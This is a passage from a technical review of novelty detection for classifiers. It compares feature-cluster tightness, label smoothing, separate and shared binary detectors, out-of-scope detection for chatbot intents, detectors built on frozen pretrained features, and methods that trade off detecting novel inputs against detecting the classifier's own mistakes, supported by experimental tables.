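The full design lowered accuracy slightly compared with ordinary networks, from 87.8% to 87.4% for VGG17 and from 84.6% to 83.9% for a ResNet-18. FPR95 fell from 94.9% to 65.1% for VGG17 and from 97.4% to 69.7% for the ResNet-18. These drops are large partly because the ordinary networks with the energy score did no better than guessing, which gives an FPR95 of 95%. A small vision transformer also detected novel pictures better with the new design, but tightness can't explain that improvement because its final clusters were looser (NC1 rose from 2.47 to 2.75).

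Variants of the VGG17 design give the most direct evidence that clusters can be too tight.

| Variant | NC1 | Accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without L2 normalization | 0.579 | 87.3% | 68.9% |
| Projector with trainable weights | 0.498 | 84.9% | 74.0% |
| Full design | 0.393 | 87.4% | 65.1% |
| Projector with one layer | 0.375 | 87.1% | 87.4% |
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 86.5% | 69.7% |
| Classifier weights fixed as well | 0.088 | 86.4% | 69.5% |

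Removing L2 normalization loosened the clusters and made detection worse, which supports the case for collapse. But the three variants with tighter clusters than the full design were all worse at both tasks. The one-layer projector's clusters were only slightly tighter, yet its detection was far worse, so NC1 alone predicts detection poorly. The results have no error bars, and accuracy differences of a point or less could be due to chance.

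### Keeping novel inputs apart

Mukhoti and colleagues address feature collapse directly. They want the distance between the features of two inputs to stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs themselves:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(h(x₁), h(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

The lower limit stops the network from merging different inputs, and the upper limit stops it from overreacting to small changes. To approximate these limits, the researchers combine residual connections with spectral normalization. A residual layer adds a correction f(x) to its input x, and spectral normalization limits how far the weights can stretch distances. If f stretches distances by a factor of at most 0.5, two inputs that are 4 apart stay at least 2 apart after the layer. However, in their digit experiments the researchers set the limit on each layer's weights to 3, which is too high for this guarantee, so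 evidence of a benefit has to come from experiments.

After training, they fit a normal distribution to the features of each class and use the overall density as the novelty score. The table shows AUROC for a WideResNet, averaged over 25 runs. In the last column, the novel pictures come from CIFAR-100 when CIFAR-10 is the known dataset, and from TinyImageNet when CIFAR-100 is the known dataset.

| Known classes | Spectral normalization | Accuracy | House numbers | Other photographs |
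|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 95.98% | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 95.97% | 97.9% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 80.26% | 87.5% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 80.98% | 87.5% | 83.1% |

Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Detection improved most, by five points, with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and TinyImageNet as the novel ones. Part of that gain only made up for a weakness in the density score, since a score based on how evenly the ordinary network spread its class probabilities already reached 81.5%. On VGG-16, which has no residual connections, spectral normalization didn't clearly improve either task. Mukhoti and colleagues didn't measure NC1, so their results don't show whether the known clusters became looser.

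### Label smoothing as a test case

Label smoothing can tighten clusters and raise accuracy, but it also changes the logits that many detectors use. With 100 bird species and a smoothing coefficient of 0.3, the target is 0.703 for the correct species and 0.003 for each of the others. Cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.703/0.003), or about 5.5. Training pushes all pictures of a species towards this same gap, which favours compact clusters. Like Mixup, label smoothing also weakens the incentive to produce the large logits that MLS and energy depend on.

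Harun and colleagues use smoothing for the first effect. They appear to have trained their ordinary networks with it too, and the second effect may be one reason energy performed so badly on them. In experiments by Vaze and colleagues, smoothing helped on TinyImageNet but not on the other small datasets.

Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *SmoothOperator* that smoothing in contrastive and similar losses changes only the pull between features, not the push that spreads them apart. In supervised contrastive learning with the settings used for birds, a picture of the same species pulls 234 times as strongly as one of another species, which would not pull at all without smoothing. Smoothing therefore weakens the pull towards the class in this loss, whereas with cross-entropy it can strengthen collapse.

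They trained a ResNet-50 on birds, cars and aircraft from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, froze it, and trained a new last layer without smoothing. This largely isolates smoothing's effect on the features. For supervised contrastive learning with MSP, ordinary smoothing raised AUROC on the easy novel classes by 1.8 to 3.1 points. On the hard ones, AUROC rose 2.3 points for birds but fell 0.7 for aircraft and 0.1 for cars. The paper gives no closed-set accuracy for the network without smoothing.

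The new method, SmoothOperator, gives each picture its own coefficient:

ε_i = 2ε · σ(−α · u_i)

Here σ turns a single logit into a probability, and u_i is the highest probability of any wrong class minus that of the correct class. With ε = 0.3 and α = 3, a clear picture with u_i = −0.9 gets a coefficient of 0.56, and a confused one with u_i = 0.2 gets 0.21. Because its coefficient is smaller, training pulls the confused picture more strongly towards its class.

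The abstract reports relative gains of up to 4.7%. The largest gain was three percentage points in OSCR area, from 64.5% to 67.5%. The next table shows typical results for SpHOR, the strongest of the four losses they tested, with MLS as the score. It gives means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Classes | Measure | Ordinary smoothing | SmoothOperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Accuracy | 77.1 ± 0.8% | 77.3 ± 0.9% |
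| Birds | AUROC, hard | 70.9 ± 0.4% | 71.5 ± 0.5% |
| Aircraft | Accuracy | 85.8 ± 0.5% | 85.9 ± 0.2% |
| Aircraft | AUROC, hard | 76.9 ± 0.2% | 77.1 ± 0.9% |
| Cars | Accuracy | 92.9 ± 0.7% | 93.3 ± 0.5% |
| Cars | AUROC, hard | 81.2 ± 0.9% | 81.3 ± 0.3% |

Across all four losses and three datasets, average accuracy rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but every difference was within the combined standard deviations of the two results. The consistent direction suggests a small real benefit. Little of it seems to come from treating each picture differently. Averaged over losses, datasets and scores, SmoothOperator raised the OSCR area on the hard classes by 0.54 points, while giving every picture in a batch the average coefficient raised it by 0.49. The average coefficient also grew during training (from 0.3 to 0.52 for SpHOR on birds), so a higher fixed coefficient might have worked just as well.

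The clusters became tighter in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the class centres moved further apart in all 12. Feature length also became better at detecting novelty, by 1.6 AUROC points on the hard classes. But in 11 of the 12 hard tests, novel pictures moved slightly closer in direction to the nearest known picture. This is a faint sign of feature collapse, and it would matter more to a detector that uses only angles.

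### Which clusters should be tight?

The evidence favours making clusters compact near the output, through L2 normalization or a suitable final layer, over pulling strongly on every feature. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that centre loss harmed detection and that L2 normalization combined with Mahalanobis distances at several layers gave better results. Such a detector can use details from earlier layers that the last layer discards.

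Fixing the scale doesn't always prevent feature collapse. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* found this collapse in networks trained with logits of a fixed length and added a loss term that makes training sensitive to distances between features. The risk may be greatest for specialized classifiers, since *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports a particularly severe loss of feature directions in networks trained on a single domain.

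A compact last layer with a score like NECO is a reasonable choice when novel classes are distant from the known ones, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. When they are close, keeping more detail seems safer than tightening the clusters further, though there is little direct evidence for this. On the hard bird species, no network in the SmoothOperator study exceeded an AUROC of 73%, while the plain classifier of Vaze and colleagues reached 79.3%, though with different pre-training and settings.

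## Is a separate binary detector better than a shared network?

A separate binary detector leaves the classifier unchanged, but in the most direct comparison it detected novel inputs less well than a shared network. The same experiment suggests that the separate detector would do better if it were trained to classify the known classes as well as to tell known inputs from outliers. Engineers can also detect novel inputs without training on outliers, by scoring the outputs of the finished classifier or the features of a large pretrained network.

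### Screening before classifying

In the simplest pipeline, every picture goes to the detector first. The detector estimates p(i|x), the probability that the picture belongs to any known class. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system rejects the picture, and otherwise the classifier names a class. To train the detector, engineers ignore the class labels and minimize

L = average over known pictures of [−log p(i|x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−log(1 − p(i|x))]

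If λ is 1, a known picture with an estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this loss, while an outlier with the same estimate adds 2.30. Training then lowers the outlier's estimate.

The classifier keeps its closed-set accuracy, but the system still rejects some inputs the classifier would have labelled correctly, because the detector mistakes them for novel ones. Combining the detector's estimate with the classifier's confidence, as in the score s3 from the theory section, can reduce the number of these errors.

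### The direct comparison

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared separate and shared training using the same network design and the same OpenImages outliers. The separate version had one network for classification and one for detection. The shared version had a single network with K + 1 outputs, one for each of the K known classes and one for the detector.

The table gives each system's classifier accuracy and its mean FPR95 over the same test sets as before. "Combined" means s3. The hybrid in the last row pairs the plain classifier with the detector from the shared network.

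| System | Score | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | Its own confidence | 95.16% | 53.01% | 77.16% | 67.57% |
| Separate networks | Detector alone | 95.16% | 23.49% | 77.16% | 32.50% |
| Separate networks | Combined | 95.16% | 21.40% | 77.16% | 41.94% |
| Shared network | Detector alone | 95.28% | 19.56% | 77.35% | 31.86% |
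| Shared network | Combined | 95.28% | 16.06% | 77.35% | 33.06% |
| Hybrid | Combined | 95.16% | 15.96% | 77.16% | 33.38% |

With the combined score, shared training lowered FPR95 by 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.9 on CIFAR-100. The separately trained classifier got 12 and 19 more images wrong out of 10,000, a difference Bitterwolf and colleagues describe as significant. Similar networks varied by more than that from run to run on CIFAR-100.

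Most of the gap in detection on CIFAR-100 comes from how the scores were combined. On its own, the separate detector was only 0.6 points behind the shared one. Adding the classifier's confidence made detection much worse, mainly because the system then accepted 69.4% of house-number images, up from 14.3%.

Suppose the detector gives a blurred photograph of a known class an estimate of 0.95, but the classifier gives its top class only 0.25. For a house number, which is novel, the detector gives 0.4 and the classifier gives 0.9. With 100 classes, s3 is 0.24 for the photograph and 0.37 for the house number, so the combined score reverses the detector's correct ranking. If the detector had given the house number 0.05, its combined score would have been only 0.05, and the ranking would have stayed correct. Two detectors that rank pictures equally well on their own can therefore produce very different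 rankings when combined with the same classifier.

Both detectors failed when the novel classes resembled the known ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the novel ones, the separate detector accepted 83.8% of the novel images as known and the shared one 77.5%, compared with only 60.4% when using the plain classifier's confidence. When the datasets were swapped, the detectors accepted 96.5% and 95.3%, no better than guessing.

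A likely reason is that a detector can tell CIFAR pictures from OpenImages by their general appearance, without learning much about what they show. Pictures from Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from, also passed the separate detector more often than they passed the plain classifier. Combining the scores brought the separate system back to 60.0% and 81.2% on the two CIFAR tests, almost exactly the plain classifier's level, so the second network added practically nothing for these novel classes.

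### Why the hybrid matters

The hybrid's classifier and detector share no weights, yet the hybrid detected novel pictures about as well as the fully shared system. The advantage of shared training therefore can't have come from sharing weights when the system runs. It more likely came from training the detector with class labels. A network that has to tell cats from trucks must learn features such as fur and wheels, which its detector output can then use too.

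This lets engineers improve detection without changing a classifier they have already tested. They can train a second network on both tasks and discard its class predictions. The second network takes as much computation to run as any other of its size. The hybrid also doesn't solve the problem of similar classes, since it still accepted 58.5% and 81.3% of the novel pictures in the two CIFAR tests.

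The detector's loss doesn't need class labels, so joint training can also use unlabeled pictures of known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the shared network worked better than outlier exposure when only 10% of the pictures of known classes had labels.

Joint training is riskier in some other fields. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) examined networks that recognize imagined movements from brain recordings. It trained a detector called DUQ either together with the feature layers or on top of finished, frozen ones. Detection did not differ significantly on any of the three datasets. But AUROC on the known movements was lower with joint training than with frozen features on two datasets (71.8% against 81.6%, and 56.1% against 59.4%) and practically the same on the third.

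### Rejecting questions to a chatbot

Chatbot designers face the same choice. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, collected 22,500 requests covering 150 known purposes, or "intents", such as transferring money, and 1,200 requests outside all of them. The out-of-scope requests are in the same style as the others and often on similar topics, so they are a harder test than images of house numbers are for an animal classifier.

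The table shows results for BERT, a pretrained language network further trained on these requests. Out-of-scope recall is the share of out-of-scope requests that the system rejects. In-scope accuracy counts a rejected in-scope request as an error, so it differs from closed-set accuracy.

| Method | Out-of-scope training examples | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
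| Extra class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Confidence threshold | None | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Binary detector, 1,000 known requests | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Binary detector with Wikipedia | 250 and 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

The extra class had the best recall, but the methods were trained on different data. The extra-class model used all 15,000 known training requests, while one version of the binary detector used only 1,000 of them, to balance the known and out-of-scope groups. The other version balanced the groups by adding Wikipedia sentences as out-of-scope examples, and these look little like requests to a chatbot. The threshold method needed no out-of-scope requests for training, though Larson and colleagues used another 100 to choose the threshold.

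BERT's result also didn't hold for every classifier. With a support vector machine, a simpler classifier, the binary detector with Wikipedia sentences had a recall of 37.7%, compared with 29.8% for an extra class trained on the same 250 requests. The detector's in-scope accuracy was lower, at 89.3% compared with 90.1%.

Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, ran a better-matched test for IBM's chatbot platform. They kept the same classification and detection algorithms and changed only how the two worked together. Their detector measures the distance from a request to its nearest training example, rather than being a binary network. The figures are averages over public benchmarks.

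| Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 90.4% | 64.8% | 74.3% |
| Confidence threshold | 85.9% | 65.2% | 79.2% |
| Detector first, then classifier | 86.9% | 74.2% | 82.5% |
| Detector lowers the classifier's confidence | 86.4% | 79.3% | 84.7% |

The last method replaces the yes-or-no screen with a discount:

final confidence = (1 − f(d)) × classifier's confidence

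Here d is the distance to the nearest training example, plus a constant if that example is out of scope. The discount f(d) equals d when d is at least 0.5. For smaller distances it is σ(a(d − 0.5)), where a is a constant, so requests close to a training example lose little confidence. The system rejects a request if its final confidence is below 0.2. At a distance of 0.7, a request with a classifier confidence of 0.8 drops to 0.24 and passes, while one with a confidence of 0.3 drops to 0.09 and is rejected. A screen that used only distance would treat both requests the same way.

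The extra class did well only on the main kind of outlier in its training data, out-of-scope requests from the same domains as the chatbot's own topics. It rejected 92.8% of these but 32.7% of out-of-scope requests from other domains. The discount method rejected 80.8% and 71.4%, respectively. Qian and colleagues call the two methods level on same-domain requests, although the extra class was 12 points ahead. A company that knows which unsupported questions its customers ask might reasonably prefer the extra class.

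### A language model as the screen

A large language model can detect out-of-scope requests without any out-of-scope training examples. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the list of 150 intents and allowed it to answer "out of scope". They compared it with RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT, trained on the same data with an extra class. Claude rejected 85.6% of out-of-scope requests and RoBERTa rejected 58.1%, but RoBERTa was more accurate on requests with known intents, scoring 96.0% to Claude's 89.2%.

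They suggest using a language model to screen requests for a fast classifier but don't test this. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how well it would work. Claude's recall and F1 (a measure that combines recall with precision) imply that it wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope requests, or 3.5%. If Claude screened every request and RoBERTa labelled those it accepted, in-scope accuracy would be between 92.5% and 96.0%, and out-of-scope recall would be at least 85.6%.

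The drawback is speed, since RoBERTa typically took 2.4 milliseconds per request and Claude took 981. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) proposes sending only uncertain requests to the language model. If one request in ten were uncertain, the average wait at those speeds would be about 100 milliseconds. However, the language model would never receive out-of-scope requests that the fast system had confidently accepted, and those are the most harmful mistakes.

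### Detectors on frozen pretrained features

If class labels help a detector mainly by giving it better features, a large pretrained network might provide those features instead. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested this with frozen networks, whose weights stay fixed. The detectors used only unlabelled inputs from the known classes and no outliers.

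One detector finds the mean μ and covariance Σ of all the known features z and scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance:

S(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion network to remove noise from known features. The network's output s(z) points towards more common features, and its strength gives a novelty score:

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where κ(z) measures how quickly s changes around z. If 100 features each follow a standard normal distribution, s(z) is −z and κ is 100. A typical feature vector has a length of about 10, so T is about 1, while a vector twice as long gives 4. Real features don't follow this distribution, so the detector compares T with its usual values for known inputs.

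The quality of the pretrained network mattered more than the choice of detector. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the novel ones, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose from 86.4% with the smallest version of DINOv3, a general image network, to 97.0% with the largest. ReSCOPED reached 96.9% with that same version. On a harder test with 200 known ImageNet classes and similar novel ones, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose from 71.4% to 86.5%.

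On the chatbot requests, the same detector scored 90.3% with features from the language model Qwen3-4B, while the best BERT system with adapted features scored 82.1%. Much of that gain may come from Qwen3 being a larger and newer network. With frozen BERT features, Barkley and colleagues' two detectors scored 79.1% and 81.5%, slightly below the adapted system.

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) provides a comparison with post-hoc scores from an ordinary classifier. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the novel ones, MSP on a trained ResNet-50 reached 74.1% and energy 75.4%. KNN on the frozen features of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, scored much higher, at 93.0%, on the same pair of datasets where the binary detectors failed.

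However, the gain is hard to interpret because the large image collections used to pretrain DINOv2 and DINOv3 probably included many of the "novel" classes.

Bhuyan also considers it a weakness that detectors on DINOv2 features accept many blurred and noisy CIFAR-10 pictures. These pictures still show known classes, so accepting them is correct for novelty detection as defined here.

### Post-hoc scores and their blind spots

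A post-hoc detector preserves closed-set accuracy by design and needs no outliers or second network. A separate detector is therefore worth adding only if it detects novel inputs noticeably better. It is most likely to do so when the classifier's features lack the information needed to recognize novelty, as in the cat and dog example of Li and colleagues.

Even when a network's features contain the information needed to detect novel pictures, a post-hoc distance score may obscure it by including irrelevant features. Li and colleagues used the novel pictures themselves to choose how many of the main directions in feature space the Mahalanobis score should use. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet networks. But directions chosen for one collection of novel pictures worsened detection of the other collections. A binary detector trained on outliers probably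 runs a similar risk, since it learns to use whatever separates those outliers from the known classes.

Engineers can test whether a better score could help before they train a second network. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, trained a linear detector on the network's own features, using labelled examples of known and novel inputs. In three of five tasks, its AUROC was between 49% and 50%, which is about chance. In such a case, a better distance score is unlikely to help and the features themselves need replacing, although a linear detector could miss a more complicated pattern. In the other two tasks, the linear detector beat all 15 ordinary detectors, so a better score could help there.

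A detector that is better at finding novel inputs can still make the whole pipeline less accurate. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that feature-based detectors recognized unfamiliar medical images better than confidence scores did. However, they were worse at predicting the classifier's mistakes, as GRAM was on ImageNet. A separate binary detector could have the same problem because it is trained without reference to the classifier's errors.

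### Do separate networks make different mistakes?

A second network is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, tested what happens when several networks share their feature layers. Their system for German traffic signs has separate networks for the type, colour and shape of a sign. It checks the answers against rules, such as that a stop sign must be red and octagonal. Each rule φ_i has a learned weight w_i, and the novelty score is

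D(x) = −(w_1 φ_1(x) + w_2 φ_2(x) + …)

where φ_i(x) is 1 if the picture satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The stop sign rule has a weight of about 4.89, so a round "stop sign" raises the score by that amount.

When type, colour and shape all used the same feature layers, the AUROC of the rules alone fell from 86.2% to 53.6%. When the rules were combined with an ensemble detector, which uses several networks, sharing the layers lowered AUROC by only one point, from 99.9% to 98.9%, but raised FPR95 from about 0.5% to 3.7%. Kirchheim and Ortmeier had expected this because shared features can lead to shared errors. If one misleading feature produces the answers "stop sign", "red" and "octagon" together, the picture breaks no rule. They did not measure how often the errors coincided, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

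This result is compatible with the advantage of shared training on CIFAR. The traffic sign system depends on disagreement between its parts, while the binary detector on CIFAR mainly needed better features. The hybrid should have had both, yet it did no better than the shared network, so correlated errors apparently did little harm in that experiment.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier also added a separate network trained to tell known pictures from auxiliary outliers, without changing the rest of the system. With the ensemble and the rules, FPR95 fell from 0.54% to 0.13% on traffic signs and from 24.8% to 8.3% on face photographs. They didn't compare this network with one that shared the classifier's features.

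Bhuyan measured how closely different detectors agree. On pictures of known classes, the scores of detectors built on CLIP, DINOv2 and an ImageNet ResNet-50 correlated at 0.17 to 0.39 with each other. Two detectors that used different versions of the same network's features correlated at about 0.92, so the second added little.

Low correlation between detectors helps only if the system combines them well. Bhuyan's system rejects a picture if any detector's score passes its threshold. Three independent detectors that each reject 5% of known pictures would together reject 14.3%, so each needs a stricter threshold to keep the total at 5%. With CIFAR-100 as the novel classes, the full system had an AUROC of 94.2%, lower than the 96.4% of its DINOv2 detector alone.

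Rejecting a sample only when both detectors flag it reduces false rejections but misses more novel samples. Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026), in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, used an electronic nose to recognize plant diseases by smell. They combined a distance score from the classifier's features with a small, separate binary network of 385 weights. The network was trained on artificial outliers, made by mixing the averages of known classes or by moving known readings further from their class centre. Each detector had a threshold meant to reject 5% of known samples. If their errors were independent, both would reject the same known sample only 0.25% of the time. The measured rate was below 1%, but the system also missed more of the novel smells.

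### Computing and updating

A separate detector of the same size as the classifier roughly doubles the computing and memory for each accepted picture. A shared network needs only one extra output, and a score such as MSP adds almost no computing. ReSCOPED falls in between when a system already runs the pretrained network for another purpose. It has about 8 million weights, trains in two minutes on one graphics processor and adds 5.4 milliseconds per request to Qwen3-4B. It can also reject a request before the language model starts generating an answer, which saves that computing. If the pretrained network runs only for detection, the detector's total also includes all of that network's computing and memory.

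A separate detector is the easiest design to update when new kinds of outlier appear, because engineers can retrain it without changing the classifier. Retraining a shared network can change every class prediction, so they have to test its accuracy again. With post-hoc scores, they have to set a new threshold, and sometimes choose a new detector, whenever the classifier changes.

Replacing only the detector still affects users. Before IBM switched its chatbots to the discount method, Qian and colleagues monitored it for months on 10% of real traffic. For more than 85% of requests, the system's highest confidence value changed by less than 10%. This mattered because customers had built their own rules around those values.

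A separate detector may need to be updated when the list of known classes grows. If engineers add a new bird species to the classifier but keep the old detector, the detector may reject images of that species before they reach the classifier.

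## How many correct answers does a rejection threshold cost?

A system whose threshold accepts 95% of known inputs loses at most five correct answers per hundred known inputs. It loses none if the classifier would have mislabelled every known input that the system rejects. Any of the three designs can lose correct answers this way, because each compares a score with a threshold. Unless every correctly classified known input scores higher than every novel one, engineers can avoid the loss completely only by lowering the threshold and accepting more novel inputs.

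### An example with 1,200 photographs

Suppose a bird classifier receives 1,000 photographs of known species and 200 of novel species. Without a rejection threshold, it would name 900 of the known ones correctly. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the known photographs and 40% of the novel ones, it accepts 950 + 80 = 1,030 photographs. The number of correct answers depends on which 50 known photographs it rejects.

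| Known photographs rejected | Correct answers left | Accepted photographs with the right name |
|---|---|---|
| None (no threshold) | 900 | 75.0% |
| 50 that the classifier had right | 850 | 82.5% |
| 45 right and 5 wrong | 855 | 83.0% |
| 50 that the classifier had wrong | 900 | 87.4% |

The three cases with a threshold all have an FPR95 of 40%, and they can have the same AUROC too. In the third row, rejection is unrelated to correctness, as Krumpl and colleagues found for GRAM on ImageNet. A score such as MSP, which tends to be lower for mistakes, gives a result between the last two rows.

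### Should a system reject its own likely mistakes?

In conventional novelty detection, the system should accept every input from a known class, even if the classifier mislabels it. If cardinals are a known class, for example, the detector gets credit for accepting a photo of a cardinal that the classifier labels a sparrow. Averly and Chao (2023) argue in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that a system should accept only the inputs that its own classifier labels correctly.

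They apply the same rule to known classes whose appearance has changed. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 24.1% of sketches of ImageNet classes, and a version pretrained with CLIP correctly classified 35.5%. Accepting all the sketches would let through many mistakes, and rejecting them all would discard correct answers. Under this rule, whether to accept a sketch depends on whether the classifier in use labels it correctly.

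Averly and Chao set the threshold so that 95% of *correctly classified* known pictures pass, instead of 95% of all known pictures. This threshold is usually stricter, because correctly classified pictures tend to score higher. With it, all five detectors they tested on ResNet-50 accepted fewer novel pictures, and MSP improved most. But getting some of that improvement means rejecting correct answers. In the last row of the table, the conventional threshold keeps all 900, and theirs would keep 855. Their threshold does make comparisons between detectors fairer, because each detector keeps the same number of correct answers.

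Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, also want to judge detectors by whether they catch the classifier's failures. But when they test on novel classes, they remove the misclassified known inputs, which in the example would leave 900 known photographs and 200 novel ones. They test error detection separately because they think including those mistakes would make the result for novel classes less clear. Their disagreement with Averly and Chao is narrow, since neither side wants to reward a detector for accepting mistakes.

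Which measure is better depends on what happens to the rejected photographs. If they go to a human expert, catching the classifier's mistakes is useful too. If a biologist searches them for new species, misclassified cardinals are false alarms, and the conventional measure fits better.

### Detecting novelty can conflict with detecting errors

Selective classification is the task of classifying inputs while refusing those on which the classifier is likely to be wrong. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and *selective risk* is the average loss on those inputs. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, extend the task to a mixture of known and novel inputs. A correct answer costs 0, an accepted mistake on a known input costs β, and an accepted novel input costs 1 − β, so

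selective risk = [β × (accepted mistakes) + (1 − β) × (accepted novel inputs)] / (all accepted inputs)

With β = 0.5, the risk in the bird example is 0.085 if rejection is unrelated to correctness and 0.063 if the system rejects only mistakes. With β = 0.2, accepting a novel bird counts four times as much as misnaming a known one, and the two risks are closer, at 0.081 and 0.072. A system could lower its risk by rejecting almost everything, so comparisons should hold the number of correct answers fixed.

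Xia and Bouganis did this with ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The table shows what each score accepts when the threshold keeps 95% of the correct answers. The novel pictures come from nine collections. The ViM score combines energy with a measure of unusual features.

| Score | Known mistakes accepted | Novel pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.13% | 43.25% |
| Energy | 69.79% | 35.32% |
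| ViM | 78.13% | 38.14% |

Energy rejects more novel pictures than MSP but also accepts more mistakes. The networks mislabelled 19% of known pictures, or 190 in every 1,000, and energy accepts about 34 more of those 190 than MSP does. If accepting a mistake is as bad as accepting a novel picture, energy is the better choice only when there are more than about 420 novel pictures per 1,000 known ones. When the novel classes closely resembled the known ones, energy accepted more mistakes and also more novel pictures (68.7%, against 59.7% for MSP).

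The same conflict appears with other networks and training methods. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested methods meant to improve calibration. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered the AUROC for separating right from wrong labels from 90.8% to 81.9%, and Mixup lowered it to 86.9%. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), added methods for novelty detection. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC for separating right from wrong labels was 84.9% with MSP, 77.7% with the maximum logit, 76.8% with energy and 74.9% with ReAct. Outlier exposure lowered it much less, to 83.8%.

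Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict by comparing the best rule for each task. To avoid mistakes, a system should follow Chow's rule:

accept x if max p(k|x) ≥ 1 − c

where c is the cost of a rejection relative to a mistake. To detect novelty, it should instead

accept x if p(x|known) / p(x|novel) > (share of novel inputs) / (share of known inputs)

In the earlier example, two classes are centred at 0 and 4 on a line. Pictures at 2 and −2 are equally far from their nearest centre, but the one at 2 could belong to either class, while the one at −2 almost certainly belongs to the first. A distance score is the same for both, so it doesn't show which is more likely to be misclassified. MSP does, but it fails for a picture at −6, which is far from both classes and still gets a probability of almost 100% for the first.

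In tests by Jaeger and colleagues, no alternative beat MSP or an averaged version of it across the full range of failures. They measured selective risk averaged over all thresholds. On wildlife photographs from camera traps, when all the species were known, this risk was 6.2% for MSP and 9.0% for the maximum logit. When some species were novel, it was 21.7% for MSP and 24.0% for the maximum logit. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the novel ones, the maximum logit was slightly better, at 22.1% compared with 22.6% for MSP.

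### SIRC and other methods that aim at both

Xia and Bouganis propose a score that keeps MSP's ability to find mistakes and adds information about novelty. They call it SIRC, for softmax information retaining combination. It works as follows:

1. Compute a score S1 from the class probabilities, such as MSP.
2. Compute a score S2 from the features. One choice is the negative of the "residual", the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the known features.
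3. Find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of S2 on known pictures, and set a = μ − 3σ and b = 1/σ.
4. Calculate C = −(S1max − S1) × (1 + exp(−b(S2 − a))), where S1max is the highest possible value of S1, and reject the picture if C is below the threshold.

A picture with an MSP of 0.9 has a C of −0.105 if its S2 is average and −0.84 if its S2 is five standard deviations below average. A picture with an MSP of 0.6 and an average S2 has a C of −0.42, so the system would reject the picture with the low S2 first, even though its MSP is higher. For most known pictures, the factor that depends on S2 stays close to 1, so SIRC ranks them much as MSP does and can still find mistakes.

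In the ResNet-50 test, SIRC with MSP and the residual accepted 34.98% of novel pictures, compared with 43.25% for MSP alone, and both accepted 52.1% of mistakes. About five sixths of the improvement on novel pictures came from two of the nine collections, textures and artificial noise. SIRC accepted 60.0% of pictures from novel classes similar to the known ones, no better than MSP.

SIRC also can't reject a picture with an MSP of exactly 1, because C is then 0 whatever S2 is. Rounding can make such values common. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded the MSP to 1 about 82% of the time. Using 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's AUROC for separating right from wrong labels from 85.9% to 94.9%. It is therefore worth checking for rounding before replacing MSP.

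Other methods change the training. Zhu and colleagues look for "flat minima", weight settings where small changes hardly affect the loss. They reason that small changes to the weights should disrupt a network less if it has a wide confidence gap between right and wrong answers, and they report good detection of both mistakes and novel inputs. They also cite OpenMix, which uses outliers from other classes to improve the detection of mistakes. For text, *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) tested a classifier of toxic comments. Discarding the lowest-scoring fifth of inputs removed 34% of the novel texts with an existing score called DICE and 60% with the paper's own method.

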